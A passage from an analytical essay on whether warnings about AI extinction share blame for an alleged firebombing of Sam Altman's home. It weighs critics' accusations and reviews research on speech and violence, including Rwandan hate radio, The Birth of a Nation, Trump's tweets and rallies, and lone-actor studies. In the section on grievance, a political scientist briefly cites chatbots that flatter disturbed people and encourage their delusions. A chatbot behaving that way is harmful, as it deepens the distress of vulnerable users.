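His history doesn't settle whether she was right. PauseAI's moderators warned him and Stop AI told him that talk of violence would get him banned, so he did meet people who urged restraint. But he stayed at the edge of both groups, and he stopped posting after Stop AI's answer. He might have attacked sooner without them, or the rebuff might have left him more isolated. Kirchner's case supports the argument better, because colleagues who knew Kirchner well noticed the danger and called the police. A small group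 that meets in person can do that much better than an open chat server with thousands of strangers.

thezvi, who thinks PauseAI's condemnation sincere, still dislikes its claim to be the peaceful path. He says that this style of talk risks inflaming things for little gain. It can also sound like a warning about what will happen if nobody listens, which is surely not what the group intended.

### Anxious young followers and the duty to warn

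Weiss-Blatt's accusation is narrower than Tan's and more plausible. She told Goldman that when Yudkowsky and others keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if "someone is driven to extreme action". She was thinking of young, anxious people looking for a purpose. She asked how long those "fueling AI panic" could expect to avoid responsibility for the results, "especially for the most vulnerable". She claims both that the warnings help cause violence and that the people who issue them are to blame.

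Moreno-Gama fits Weiss-Blatt's description fairly well. He was 20 at the time of the attack, said the arguments worried him, and called himself a crusader. But the description was loose enough to fit a great many young people, and she didn't say how many of them become dangerous or whether they would be calmer without the warnings. She also pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time may be left. Nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama watched it. Elmore replied that he had posted on a global server separate from her American organisation and never got any further towards an official role. She said critics were smearing her group by connecting it to him.

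People who give the warnings also argue, more generally, that they can't withhold a true warning just because somebody may misuse it. A poster called florence, whom thezvi quotes, said that many critics must believe one of two absurd things: that no new technology could threaten humanity's existence, or that if one did, nobody would be allowed to say so.

Critics can reply that the forecast isn't true. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in September, the psychologist Steven Pinker called most of the doomers' scenarios "preposterous". He was declining a public debate with Alexander, the blogger who had written against the term "stochastic terrorism". In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published in November, Pinker criticized a scenario Alexander had co-written, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander has put the chance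 that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

If Pinker is right, the warnings do less good than the people issuing them think, which makes a given risk of violence harder to justify. His objection is therefore relevant to blame, but it differs from Krishnan's. The subheading of the September letter says only that doomerism "may be counterproductive". Pinker also tells Alexander that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person. This distinction protects Pinker when he calls the scenarios preposterous and Alexander when he publishes them, but not someone who calls an AI researcher a murderer.

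A rule about warnings should govern how people give them, not depend on whether opponents think they are false, because opponents always do. Journalists who cover suicide face a similar problem, and many newsrooms report deaths truthfully but leave out details of the method and tell readers where to find help. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos suggested a similar approach when he said that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". thezvi likewise says that anyone whose rhetoric is repeated by violent people should examine it closely. Both concede part of Weiss-Blatt's point, but neither accepts that a speaker is responsible for everyone who ever posted on a public server.

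### The words "stochastic terrorism"

Most of the accusers described stochastic terrorism without using the term. David Shapiro, a longtime critic of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much work on AI risk), was an exception. *AI's First Terrorist Attack?*, an article on the website of the company Stork.AI that summarises his video, reports that he saw the firebombing as a form of stochastic terrorism. He pointed to online discussions in which people advocated firebombing data centres or said they would go to jail to stop AI.

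Shapiro was more careful than the label "stochastic terrorism" suggests. According to the summary, he warned against judging the suspect too soon and mentioned mental illness as a possible factor. He also worried that the public might start to see lawful critics as terrorists rather than just doomers. But his choice of words invites that confusion, because the term usually means that the speaker, rather than the attacker, is the terrorist.

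A poster called Tenobrus rejected the term "stochastic terrorism" in a tirade that closes thezvi's discussion of the accusers. Tenobrus called it an unfalsifiable way to tie opponents to crimes they had nothing to do with. He wrote that it was wrong when the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez applied it to Republicans who criticised her, and when the right applied it to protests against immigration agents. He thought it was just as wrong to apply it now to AI safety advocates and journalists who had written negative things about Altman. Someone replied with Henry II's supposed words about a troublesome priest. Tenobrus answered that this was "straightforward incitement" and entirely different.

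Tenobrus is admirably consistent in defending people on both sides, including the New Yorker's reporters, but "unfalsifiable" goes too far. A single attack can rarely show whether a kind of speech makes violence more common, but researchers might be able to tell from many attacks by comparing places or periods with more and less of that speech. It would be more defensible for Tenobrus to say that people who make the accusation after one attack almost never have that kind of evidence.

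### Requests for calmer language

Some people asked only for a change of tone. Altman ended his post by calling for less heated rhetoric and tactics, and for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally". Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, wanted the nation to reflect on how it talks about AI. Alioto told Shapira that it "makes no sense" to hold him culpable for other people's crimes, but said that violent rhetoric does harm and makes the speaker's own argument harder to hear. People can reasonably ask for calmer language without proving that warnings caused the attack, as long as it might help and has few downsides.

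Alioto wanted people who fear AI to imitate Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, rather than the Weather Underground, a radical group that bombed the US Capitol. He pointed out that the world had perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 nuclear warheads in the 1980s and has about 12,000 or fewer today. His advice may be good, but his historical comparison is weak. The Weather Underground bombed the Capitol over the war in Indochina, not nuclear weapons, and the end of the Cold War did much more than Sagan to shrink the arsenals.

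Writing in Tech Policy Press in July, Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, asked AI leaders to be open about risks but to avoid "doomerism", and to base what they say on facts rather than fear. Hers was the most developed request of this kind, and she addressed it mainly to the industry. Her examples of apocalyptic talk come from Altman, Musk, Anthropic and the investor Peter Thiel, who has lectured on the coming of the Antichrist.

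Abrams relies largely on comparisons with other movements. Islamic State used visions of the end of days to make ordinary moral rules seem no longer to apply, and some white supremacists attack power stations and other infrastructure to hasten a collapse. Apocalyptic belief can therefore accompany extreme violence, but both movements also glorified killing, which PauseAI and MIRI do not. Closer to AI, she cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence. None of the dead, who included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, was building AI.

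One of her own figures also suggests that such beliefs rarely lead to attacks. In a 2022 poll, nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, hardly any of whom will ever attack anyone. The comparison isn't exact, because many of them expect God to end the world and so have no person to attack over it.

It is also unclear what Abrams would allow. One statement she objects to is Altman's Senate testimony that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". That is a very mild warning, and he gave it to legislators who were considering whether to regulate his company. Platformer put it to Altman that if AI may be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, as he once wrote, people should be expected to "(non-violently) freak out". It added that it wasn't clear what turning down the rhetoric would mean.

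thezvi gives more usable advice, perhaps because he shares the fear. Besides dropping the words "murderer" and "evil", he wants people to stop saying that the labs brought an attack on themselves or that violence is the inevitable result of failing to stop them. He would still let people give high estimates of the chance of extinction, so long as they believe them. Following this advice would cost a campaigner almost nothing. The phrase "inevitable result" is also uncomfortably close to Krishnan's "logical outcome", and a person who gives up one should probably give up the other.

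### The industry's own warnings

The most common reply to the accusers was that AI executives had been saying the same things for years. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2025 he compared AI development to the Manhattan Project and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking what they had done. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke in 2014 of "summoning the demon". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that humanity "needs to wake up".

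Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* turned the accusation on AI executives. It argues that they are the doomers, because they used frightening predictions partly to sell their products, and that they now want everyone to calm down. Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had described doomers as people with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" and said the company should do better at explaining why AI will be good for people. Gizmodo objected to hearing this from a company whose own chief executive had talked about the end of the world. OpenAI's official statement after the attack was more generous than Lehane's remarks, calling a robust debate "an important part of a healthy democracy".

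This is an effective charge of inconsistency, because Lehane can't call it irresponsible to say AI might end the world without including Altman. But it doesn't refute the claim that such warnings lead to violence. If they do, the executives' warnings may be dangerous too, perhaps more so, because listeners have less reason to suspect exaggeration from someone whose business would suffer if people believed the warning. An executive who predicts catastrophe and keeps building AI also gives an angry listener someone to blame.

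The accusers could answer that executives usually also promise enormous benefits and assure listeners that careful people are in charge. Altman, unlike Yudkowsky, doesn't say that the project is bound to kill everyone. But there is no evidence that this difference in message matters much to the rare listener who turns violent.

Gizmodo then suggests that anyone who testified to building something that could end life on earth should expect to leave in handcuffs, and asks whether AI executives should go to jail for making terrorist threats. But a threat expresses an intention to do harm, and Altman was describing a risk he said he wanted to avoid. Treating his forecast as a threat is the same error critics make when they treat Yudkowsky's as a call to violence.

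Some evidence from the case suggests that the industry's words reached Moreno-Gama. In RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, military veteran Wes Martin says that the suspect's "manifesto" quotes Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and his forecast that such systems could arrive as early as 2026. He says it also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Martin must mean the suspect's Substack posts, at least in part, because he also says that the FBI has not released the document found at the arrest.

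Martin rightly says that Amodei bears no responsibility, but he doesn't apply the same standard to everyone else. He quotes Weiss-Blatt on the responsibility of people who spread panic, and his main evidence against them is also that the suspect had read and repeated their ideas. Being quoted by the suspect isn't enough to make either Amodei or Yudkowsky responsible.

The quotation also complicates Martin's conclusion that the apocalyptic framing of AI has become dangerous in itself and that people may have to tone it down. The phrase "country of geniuses" comes from "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay in which Amodei describes how AI could cure diseases and end poverty. Someone who already believes that powerful AI will kill everyone can find confirmation in an optimistic forecast that it will arrive soon. Softening the warnings would not remove such forecasts unless the companies also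 stopped boasting.

### Grievance, inevitability and closed channels

Several researchers doubted that the warnings were the main explanation. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily lump together groups that want to destroy technology by force and groups that want regulation or a pause. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century. By his account, they objected to how employers were introducing machines rather than to the machines themselves, and turned to violence after nobody listened.

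*Beyond Misuse*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, generalises the idea, arguing that attacks of this kind tend to come when people think a technology is doing concentrated harm, institutions won't help them, and they can identify who is responsible. The experts who spoke to Combs in July added that talk of AI as inevitable can make people desperate. On this view, an executive who says nobody can stop AI may do as much damage as a campaigner who says it will kill everyone. Platformer connects the argument to lobbying, noting that Altman tells people to trust democracy while OpenAI has opposed a California safety bill, worked to weaken the EU's AI Act and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm.

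Moreno-Gama's complaint about the "insecure men at the top" gives this account some support, since it expresses a grievance about power as well as a fear of death. But the fear of death made the grievance so urgent, and nobody has shown that he knew or cared about OpenAI's lobbying. Some political channels were also still open. He told his interviewer that he wanted limits on data centres, and in the week after the attack Maine was about to become the first state to pause their construction.

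Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, declined to choose between explanations. He told Feiner to imagine a labour movement with reasonable worries about disruption, then add fear of an AI apocalypse, then add chatbots that flatter disturbed people and encourage their delusions. The Spectator described "a pulse of anti-modernity" running through a scattered series of attacks, and an expert quoted by the television station KRDO said it was "not unusual" for movements like this one to produce a radical flank. These are reasonable ideas about violence in general, but they don't explain why this man acted when almost everyone exposed to the same influences did not, and neither does blaming extinction warnings.

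Part of the explanation may be unrelated to AI. Robert Pape, who studies political violence at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials and corporations in support of their beliefs. thezvi points out that threats against politicians of both parties have also risen, which theories about AI doomers can't explain.

There was also very little AI-related violence to explain. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) said four days after the firebombing that there was no clear trend. In November, GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) still used only "may" for the link in its title. thezvi predicts that over the next several years, most concern about AI-related violence will have nothing to do with extinction. The early figures fit his prediction.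 The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton, which tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Its records include a case in Ypsilanti, Michigan, where masked protesters who objected to a planned computing facility went to a utility board member's home and one of them allegedly smashed a printer on the lawn.

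## Radio, film and tweets: studies of violence after speech

There have been too few AI-related attacks for anyone to tell from the count whether extinction warnings make violence more common, and little can be learned from a single attack. Suppose, for example, that people would attack an AI executive 0.2 times a year on average without the warnings, or once every five years, and 0.3 times a year with them. The warnings would then multiply the rate by r = 1.5. The fraction of attacks that would not have happened without the warnings, called the attributable share, would be (r − 1)/r, or one third.

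If attacks happen independently of one another at a rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Over three years, that is about 45 per cent without the warnings and 59 per cent with them, so an attack would not be very surprising in either case. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the warnings had this effect or none should raise the probability that they had it from 50 to 57 per cent after three years with at least one attack, or lower it to 43 per cent after three years without any.

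Waiting for more attacks would not help much. Even a researcher who knew that the old rate was exactly 0.2 attacks a year would need about 140 years of records to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 0.3 by the usual statistical standards. The share of attacks attributable to the warnings also depends on which attacks one counts. If the warnings only redirect a man who would have attacked somebody anyway, they increase attacks on the AI industry but not the total number of attacks.

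Researchers therefore study more common kinds of violence and compare many places or days. Their main difficulty is that people choose what they listen to. In a town where a hateful broadcaster is popular, people were probably hateful already, so violence there is weak evidence that the broadcasts caused it. The best studies use cases where chance determined who heard the speech, such as when a hill blocked a radio signal.

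### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority carried out a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which in effect became the voice of the new government, called Tutsis cockroaches, urged their extermination and described killing them as self-defence. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused.

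RTLM had two transmitters, one on a high mountain and one in the capital. Rwanda is so hilly that one village could receive the station while another nearby could not. Yanagizawa-Drott used software to predict reception in 1,065 villages. He then compared villages within the same commune, a local district, after allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. To measure participation in the genocide, he counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence, about 77,000 in the category for militias and other organised groups and 432,000 in the category for individuals.

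Full reception raised the number of people prosecuted in a village by 62 to 69 per cent, compared with no reception. But most villages had little reception, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide to the station, or 10 per cent of the total, which means the broadcasts multiplied participation by about 1.1. The share was much larger among the militias, at about 22,000 of 77,000. Most of those 22,000 joined because neighbouring villages had reception, not because their own did. The broadcasts probably won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

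Yanagizawa-Drott ran the same test on Radio Rwanda, the older national station, which was much less extreme. Its reception had no detectable effect, so the RTLM result doesn't seem to come from access to radio in general. Because prosecutions might be a poor measure of violence, he also checked them against a household survey that recorded how many of a mother's children had died. Deaths were higher where RTLM's signal was better.

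Danning (2018), who worked for a free-speech group, objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that nobody measured who listened. Danning points out that people in the region often carried radios to the fields or gathered where the signal was good. One militia member used to spend his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then climb down and tell people what he had heard. About a third of households owned a radio in the 1991 census, though by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only a fifth of the population had reception.

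Danning also found that a village's radio reception doesn't help to predict how many people the courts prosecuted there. Interviews with perpetrators give these doubts some support. The political scientist Scott Straus spoke to 210 perpetrators and concluded that local people had mobilised most of them. He also noted that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing.

The objection about listening is weaker than it looks. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, exposure differed less between villages than the map indicates, and the comparison would normally understate the station's effect. The prediction test is a more serious concern, though a cause that accounts for only a tenth of the violence may improve predictions too little to notice. RTLM probably added to the killing, but the 10 per cent figure is much less certain than readers might assume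 from how often it is repeated.

Listeners also learned from the station that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that it would treat Hutus who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of moderate Hutus. A listener could therefore have joined in out of greed or fear without believing the station's claims that Tutsis were cockroaches.

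### A film on tour

RTLM's broadcasters wanted people dead, but D. W. Griffith, who directed *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), insisted that he did not want to inflame anyone. His film portrays Black men as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes who save white families from them, and in one scene the Klan lynches a man. Around 10 million Americans saw it in its first two years.

*The Birth of a Nation* needed an orchestra and special equipment, so it travelled from town to town for almost five years. Ang (2022) used newspaper advertisements to work out when the film reached each of 621 counties, then compared the weeks before and after its arrival with the same weeks elsewhere in the state. In the month after the film arrived, lynchings rose to roughly four times their usual rate.

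This figure rests on very few events. It amounts to three or four extra lynchings across all 621 counties, and only 15 of the counties had a lynching or a race riot in the following year. By the standard calculation, chance alone would produce a jump in lynchings this large about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. For riots, it would do so 30 per cent of the time. Ang also shuffled the arrival dates at random 500 times, and none of the shuffled schedules produced as large a jump in lynchings as the real one. He found little sign of violence after screenings of *Mickey*, a hit comedy from 1918. The arrival of *The Birth of a Nation* probably did set off some lynchings, but a handful more or fewer would have greatly changed the fourfold estimate.

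Ang has more data on what happened later. The original Klan had dissolved in the 1870s. William Simmons, a preacher, refounded it a few months after the film's premiere and recruited through newspaper advertisements beside the showtimes in Atlanta. His Klan copied the white robes and burning crosses from the film. Ang estimates that showing the film made a county more than 60 percentage points more likely to have a Klan chapter by 1930. To get this figure, he compared counties that had a theatre in 1914, and so could show the film, with counties that didn't. Places with theatres differ in other ways, but Kansas provides a check. Its governor banned the film, and theatres there did not predict where the Klan would appear.

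If Griffith meant what he said, a work can lead to violence that its maker never wanted. But the film did far more than describe a danger. It showed a lynching as justice, and its admirers could then join a real organisation and wear its uniform. As in Rwanda, much of the effect seems to have come through people recruiting others.

Ang cites work by Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna, who found that assaults fall on days when violent films draw large audiences, apparently because the people most likely to commit them are at the cinema. PauseAI reasons similarly when it claims that a peaceful movement keeps frightened people occupied, though an evening at the cinema is very different from two years on a chat server.

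### Trump's tweets

Neither of these cases looks much like stochastic terrorism, in which isolated strangers act on what a distant speaker has said. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Mueller and Schwarz, 2022) examines a closer case. Reported hate crimes against Muslims in the United States doubled after the 2016 presidential primaries, and Mueller and Schwarz studied whether the increase was connected to Donald Trump's use of Twitter.

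Mueller and Schwarz first looked at whether the rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes was larger in counties where more people used Twitter. Such counties differ from others in many ways, so they made use of an accident in Twitter's history. The service first became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and the home counties of people who joined that month still had unusually many users years later. Because interest in the festival might itself matter, they controlled for how many of its followers in each county had joined Twitter earlier. They estimated that the increase in hate crimes was 32 per cent larger where Twitter use was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much counties typically differ.

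Several checks support this. Before Trump's campaign, hate crimes had not been rising faster in counties with more early joiners, and these counties saw no corresponding change in property crimes such as car theft. *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* (Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis and also got 32 per cent, although the relationship weakened when populous counties were given more weight.

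That result is about Twitter as a whole, and Trump's own posts were only part of what people saw there. To isolate the effect of his posts, Mueller and Schwarz used the days he played golf, of which there were about 92 in 2017. He tweeted about as often on those days as on others, but roughly twice as often about Muslims, perhaps because he was away from policy meetings or because a former caddie was helping with his account. If golf has no other connection with hate crime, his golf schedule varies the timing of his tweets about Muslims almost as if at random. Hate crimes tended to rise about two days after the tweets.

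The size of this effect is very uncertain. The golf method implies that a typical increase in tweets about Muslims raised hate crimes by about half, whereas the plain correlation implies about 2 per cent. Mueller and Schwarz suggest that the plain correlation understates the effect because Trump may have tweeted about Muslims when hostility to them was otherwise weak. That is possible, but their data covered only one year of golf and 34 hostile tweets, and they call this part of the analysis suggestive.

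Two of their other findings bear more directly on the charge against AI warnings. The extra hate crimes seem to have come entirely from people who acted alone, as the theory of stochastic terrorism would predict. They also appeared only in counties with at least one active hate group, so Twitter seems to have stirred up people where hatred of minorities already had a following and had little effect elsewhere. The crimes include vandalism as well as assault, so even in this study most of the violence was much less serious than a firebombing.

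### Trump's rallies

A better-known claim about Trump held up much less well. In *Counties that hosted a 2016 Trump rally saw a 226 percent increase* (2019), Martinez-Ebers, Branton and Feinberg reported that hate crimes had more than tripled in counties where he held campaign rallies. They called the evidence suggestive. But after a white supremacist murdered 22 people in El Paso that August, the figure spread through the national press, and leading Democrats blamed Trump's language for violence.

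In Reason's *No, Trump Rallies Didn't Increase Hate Crimes by 226 Percent*, Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton describe repeating the Trump rally study with the same kinds of data and the same method, and getting nearly the same result. But when they applied the method to Hillary Clinton's rallies, hers appeared to increase hate incidents even more than his did. This happened because candidates hold rallies in populous places, which have more of every crime. Orange County, California, with over three million residents, had two Trump rallies and five reported hate incidents, while Orange County, Indiana, with fewer than 20,000, had none of either. Once Lilley and Wheaton allowed for population, the effect of Trump's rallies was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

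PolitiFact also noted that a rise from one hate crime to three is a 200 per cent increase, and that in a small county the difference could result from how the police record crimes.

Feinberg, Branton and Martinez-Ebers returned to the question in *The Trump Effect* (2022), comparing incidents shortly before and after rallies, including antisemitic acts and white-supremacist propaganda. They cited Lilley and Wheaton's criticism and still found a significant rise, but described it as "limited" in size. Comparing the same place before and after is a much better method, because a county's population hardly changes in a few weeks. *Inflammatory Political Campaigns and Racial Bias in Policing* reports a before-and-after result from 35 million traffic stops. After a Trump rally, the probability that a stopped driver was Black rose by 5.74 per cent, and the effect lasted for up to 60 days. The rallies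 may well have changed how some people behaved, though traffic stops are very different from murder.

Anyone blaming AI warnings for violence could easily repeat the original mistake. The San Francisco Bay Area has most of the leading AI companies and many people who worry about extinction, and it was the site of the best-known attack. All three would be found in the same place even if the worry had no effect on the attack, because the companies attract both campaigners and attackers.

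### Violent metaphors and support for violence

Experiments avoid this problem by assigning messages at random. Before the 2010 midterm elections, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran two national experiments and a local one in which people saw one of two versions of the same political message. According to his account in Good Authority, the plain version had lines such as "I will work hard to get our economy back on track." The other used mild violent metaphors, the sort politicians use when they promise to fight for something. Among people with aggressive personalities, the metaphors greatly increased support for violence against political authorities, and the effect was strongest in young adults.

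The random assignment makes this good evidence that words can change what some people say about violence. But Kalmoe measured only questionnaire answers, which are very different from attacks. And if a promise to fight for the economy is enough to raise support for violence among aggressive people, then almost every politician has raised it, so raising it can't be enough reason to blame a speaker.

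In 2022 the political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues argued that surveys badly overstate support for political violence, partly because some respondents don't pay attention. If 3 per cent of people support political violence and a tenth of respondents answer yes or no at random, a survey will report almost 8 per cent support. The questions are often vague as well, so one person who says yes may be thinking of a scuffle at a protest and another of murder. When Westwood and colleagues accounted for both problems, their estimates centred on about 3 per cent, roughly a sixth of what earlier surveys had suggested.

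The same caution applies to newer surveys. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025*, which covered more than 8,000 people, found that 35.6 per cent thought violence usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims, up from 32.3 per cent a year earlier. The share who were highly willing to commit violence themselves did not change. Careless answers can inflate the first figure, because a list of 20 gives people many chances to say yes. If each person had a 2 per cent chance of carelessly saying yes to each item, independently of the others, about a third would say yes at least once. Real mistakes are not so evenly spread, and some of the support is surely genuine.

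In *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.*, a Gallup survey by Maese and Ritter, 16 per cent of respondents said that political violence was "sometimes OK". Young adults were the most likely to say so, and the answer was linked to feelings of isolation. This fits Weiss-Blatt's worry about lonely young people but doesn't show whether warnings about AI make them more dangerous. More recently, a preprint listed in *Political Violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, reports that support for political violence fell in mid-2026, soon after the attack on Altman's home. An attack can evidently happen without a rise in public support.

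### What is known about lone actors

Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. Nearly all were men, but Gill and his colleagues found no common profile beyond that. The attacks were rarely impulsive. Other people usually knew about the person's grievance, beliefs or plans, and many of the 119 had been in contact with a wider movement.

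Altay, Baykal-Gürsoy and Hemmer (2020), in *Behavior Associations in Lone Actor Terrorists*, compiled data on about 190 lone actors in the United States, with a median age of 31. The most common personal triggers were the end of a relationship, losing a job or a place as a student, and becoming mentally or physically ill. Altay and colleagues also summarise research by Bart Schuurman and others on cases in North America and Europe between 1985 and 2015, in which 86 per cent of the attackers had told someone about their ideas for an attack, in person or online, and 62 per cent had been in contact with extremists.

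The allegations against Moreno-Gama match much of this. He had talked about "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", he had been on the fringes of two campaign groups, and his lawyer says that his mental health was deteriorating. The alleged weeks of planning are also typical. But such signs are far more common than attacks, so they alone don't show that somebody should have stopped him. Suppose that one person in a million will attack, that 86 per cent of attackers talk about it first, and that one in a thousand of everyone else says similar things without meaning them. Then more than 1,100 harmless people talk this way for every attacker who does. A podcast producer or a volunteer moderator is unlikely to pick out the attacker, but can still report the worst remarks to people trained to assess them.

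These studies provide much less evidence about what speech does, because they describe attackers and leave out the people who had the same troubles, read the same things and hurt nobody. Finding that every attacker in a sample had listened to a certain broadcaster would be striking only if most other people hadn't.

Altay and colleagues also describe Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko's model of radicalisation as two pyramids, one of opinion and one of action. People who feel a moral duty to defend a cause are at the top of the first, and terrorists are at the top of the second. Most people at the top of the opinion pyramid never commit violence, and some attackers never moved up it. Critics who call violence the "logical outcome" of believing that AI will kill everyone treat the two pyramids as one. Persuading someone of that belief may move him up the opinion pyramid, but that alone doesn't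 put him on the action pyramid.

### Fear of technology

At least one study has looked directly at fear of technology. Jordyn Abrams, writing for GNET in November 2026, quotes its finding of a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults.

An association like this could arise in several ways. The fear may lead people to support violence, or people who distrust institutions may be more inclined to both. Careless answers could also produce part of it, because a respondent who agrees with every statement will appear both to fear technology and to support violence. And "technological fear" may cover losing a job or being watched as well as extinction. The finding gives some support to the accusers' suspicion, but on its own it can't show that warnings cause violence, or even that the association is due to fear of extinction rather than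 other fears about technology.

Abrams focuses mainly on online posts. She argues that anti-technology content on social media can draw people towards violence, either because they come to want technology destroyed or because existing extremist groups exploit their grievances. She distinguishes movements whose sole aim is to destroy technology from older ones, such as anarchist and eco-fascist groups, that have taken up hostility to technology alongside their other causes. They tend to see technology as a single "mega-machine" that reduces people to cogs, an outlook much like the Unabomber's.

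Yudkowsky and PauseAI, by contrast, don't object to industrial society. Yudkowsky objects to superintelligence because he thinks it would kill people, not because it would make them cogs. A simple count of anti-technology posts would mix these views together. Abrams argues from selected examples, which can show that such content exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is or how often it leads to violence.

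### Applying the findings to extinction warnings

The causal studies make it hard to argue that speech never leads to violence. One uncomfortable parallel with AI warnings is that RTLM presented murder as self-defence against people it said were about to destroy its listeners. A person who believes that a few executives will soon kill everyone could reason in the same way. But RTLM also demanded the killing and sometimes told listeners where to find particular victims. In the AI dispute, the nearest equivalent to those broadcasts is the document containing names and addresses that police say they found on Moreno-Gama, rather than a forecast in a book.

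The estimates from these studies do not apply to warnings about AI. In all three of the main studies, the speech encouraged contempt for an ethnic or religious group that many people already hated. Killers in Rwanda had the government's backing. Lynchers acted in crowds and could usually expect their neighbours to approve. Trump was a presidential candidate and then president, and cable news repeated what he said. People who warn about extinction have no comparable power to promise impunity, and when someone attacked Altman's home, the main campaign groups condemned the attack at once.

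The potential victims are also fewer and harder to reach. An angry man can find a mosque in most American cities, but only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies, and prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas to California to reach one. That should keep the number of attacks low, though the risk is concentrated on those few people.

These studies are probably most useful for showing which listeners respond. Mueller and Schwarz found an effect only where hate groups were active, and Kalmoe found his among aggressive people. Danning mentions a study of Nazi radio by Maja Adena and others, which found that antisemitic propaganda led to more denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had long been strong, but backfired where it had been weak. If AI warnings work similarly, they will make almost no listeners more violent, and any effect will be concentrated among people who are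 already angry, unstable or attracted to violence. Such people might respond more to the word "murderer" than to a probability estimate, since the broadcasts, the film and the tweets all vilified a group of people. But this is only a guess, because Kalmoe found an effect from mild metaphors in nonpartisan messages, and none of these studies compared accusations with forecasts.

Even a real effect might be tiny for each listener. In the example at the start, the warnings cause 0.1 extra attacks a year. If ten million people hear them, that is one extra attack a year for every hundred million listeners. The attributable share would still be a third, which sounds much worse but describes the same effect.

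A more direct test would use threats instead of attacks, because threats are far more common. Researchers could count threats against AI company staff in the weeks before and after a burst of publicity for the warnings, such as the publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September 2025. They could then compare these counts with threats against executives in other industries over the same weeks. The companies hold most of the records and would have to release them. Researchers would also have to check whether staff had just become more likely to report threats, as one would expect after a firebombing.

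## The murder of George Tiller and the moral responsibility of speakers

Even a careful count of threats could not show whether the people whose words provoked them had done wrong. Americans argued about that question in 2009, after Scott Roeder murdered George Tiller, a doctor whom the television host Bill O'Reilly had denounced for four years.

### Tiller, O'Reilly and Roeder

Tiller worked in Wichita, Kansas, and was one of the few American doctors who performed abortions late in pregnancy. An anti-abortion activist shot him in the arms in 1993. He wore body armour from 1998, when the FBI told him that militants were targeting him.

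Bill O'Reilly first named George Tiller on his Fox News programme in February 2005. Holan (2009), in *Bill O'Reilly called George Tiller "a baby killer" without attribution*, searched the transcripts and found at least 42 mentions of Tiller before the murder. In 24 of them O'Reilly called him a baby killer, usually as if it were his name. Salon's *O'Reilly's campaign against murdered doctor* (2009) collected other remarks, including one about "Nazi stuff" and a comparison to al-Qaeda. In 2006 O'Reilly began a sentence with "if I could get my hands on Tiller" and then broke off to say "Can't be vigilantes", according to Truthdig's *O'Reilly*.

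Some of this was ordinary journalism. In June 2007, O'Reilly reported that some Kansas authorities suspected Tiller of performing late abortions without a serious medical reason, according to Fox News' transcript of the programme, *'The Factor' Comes Face-to-Face With Kansas Abortion Doctor, George Tiller* (2007). But the same evening he said that anyone who prevented the state from stopping Tiller had "blood on their hands", and that the governor already did.

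In March 2009 a jury acquitted Tiller of misdemeanours under the state's abortion law. O'Reilly told viewers that the jury had acquitted him "of murdering babies", which was not the charge, and that there had to be "a special place in hell for this guy". Nine weeks later, on 31 May, Roeder shot Tiller in the head at the church where he was serving as an usher.

Roeder said he had killed Tiller because "preborn children's lives were in imminent danger". His lawyers wanted the jury to consider voluntary manslaughter, which in Kansas covers people who kill in the honest but unreasonable belief that the circumstances justify deadly force. The judge refused, and the jury took less than 40 minutes to convict Roeder of murder.

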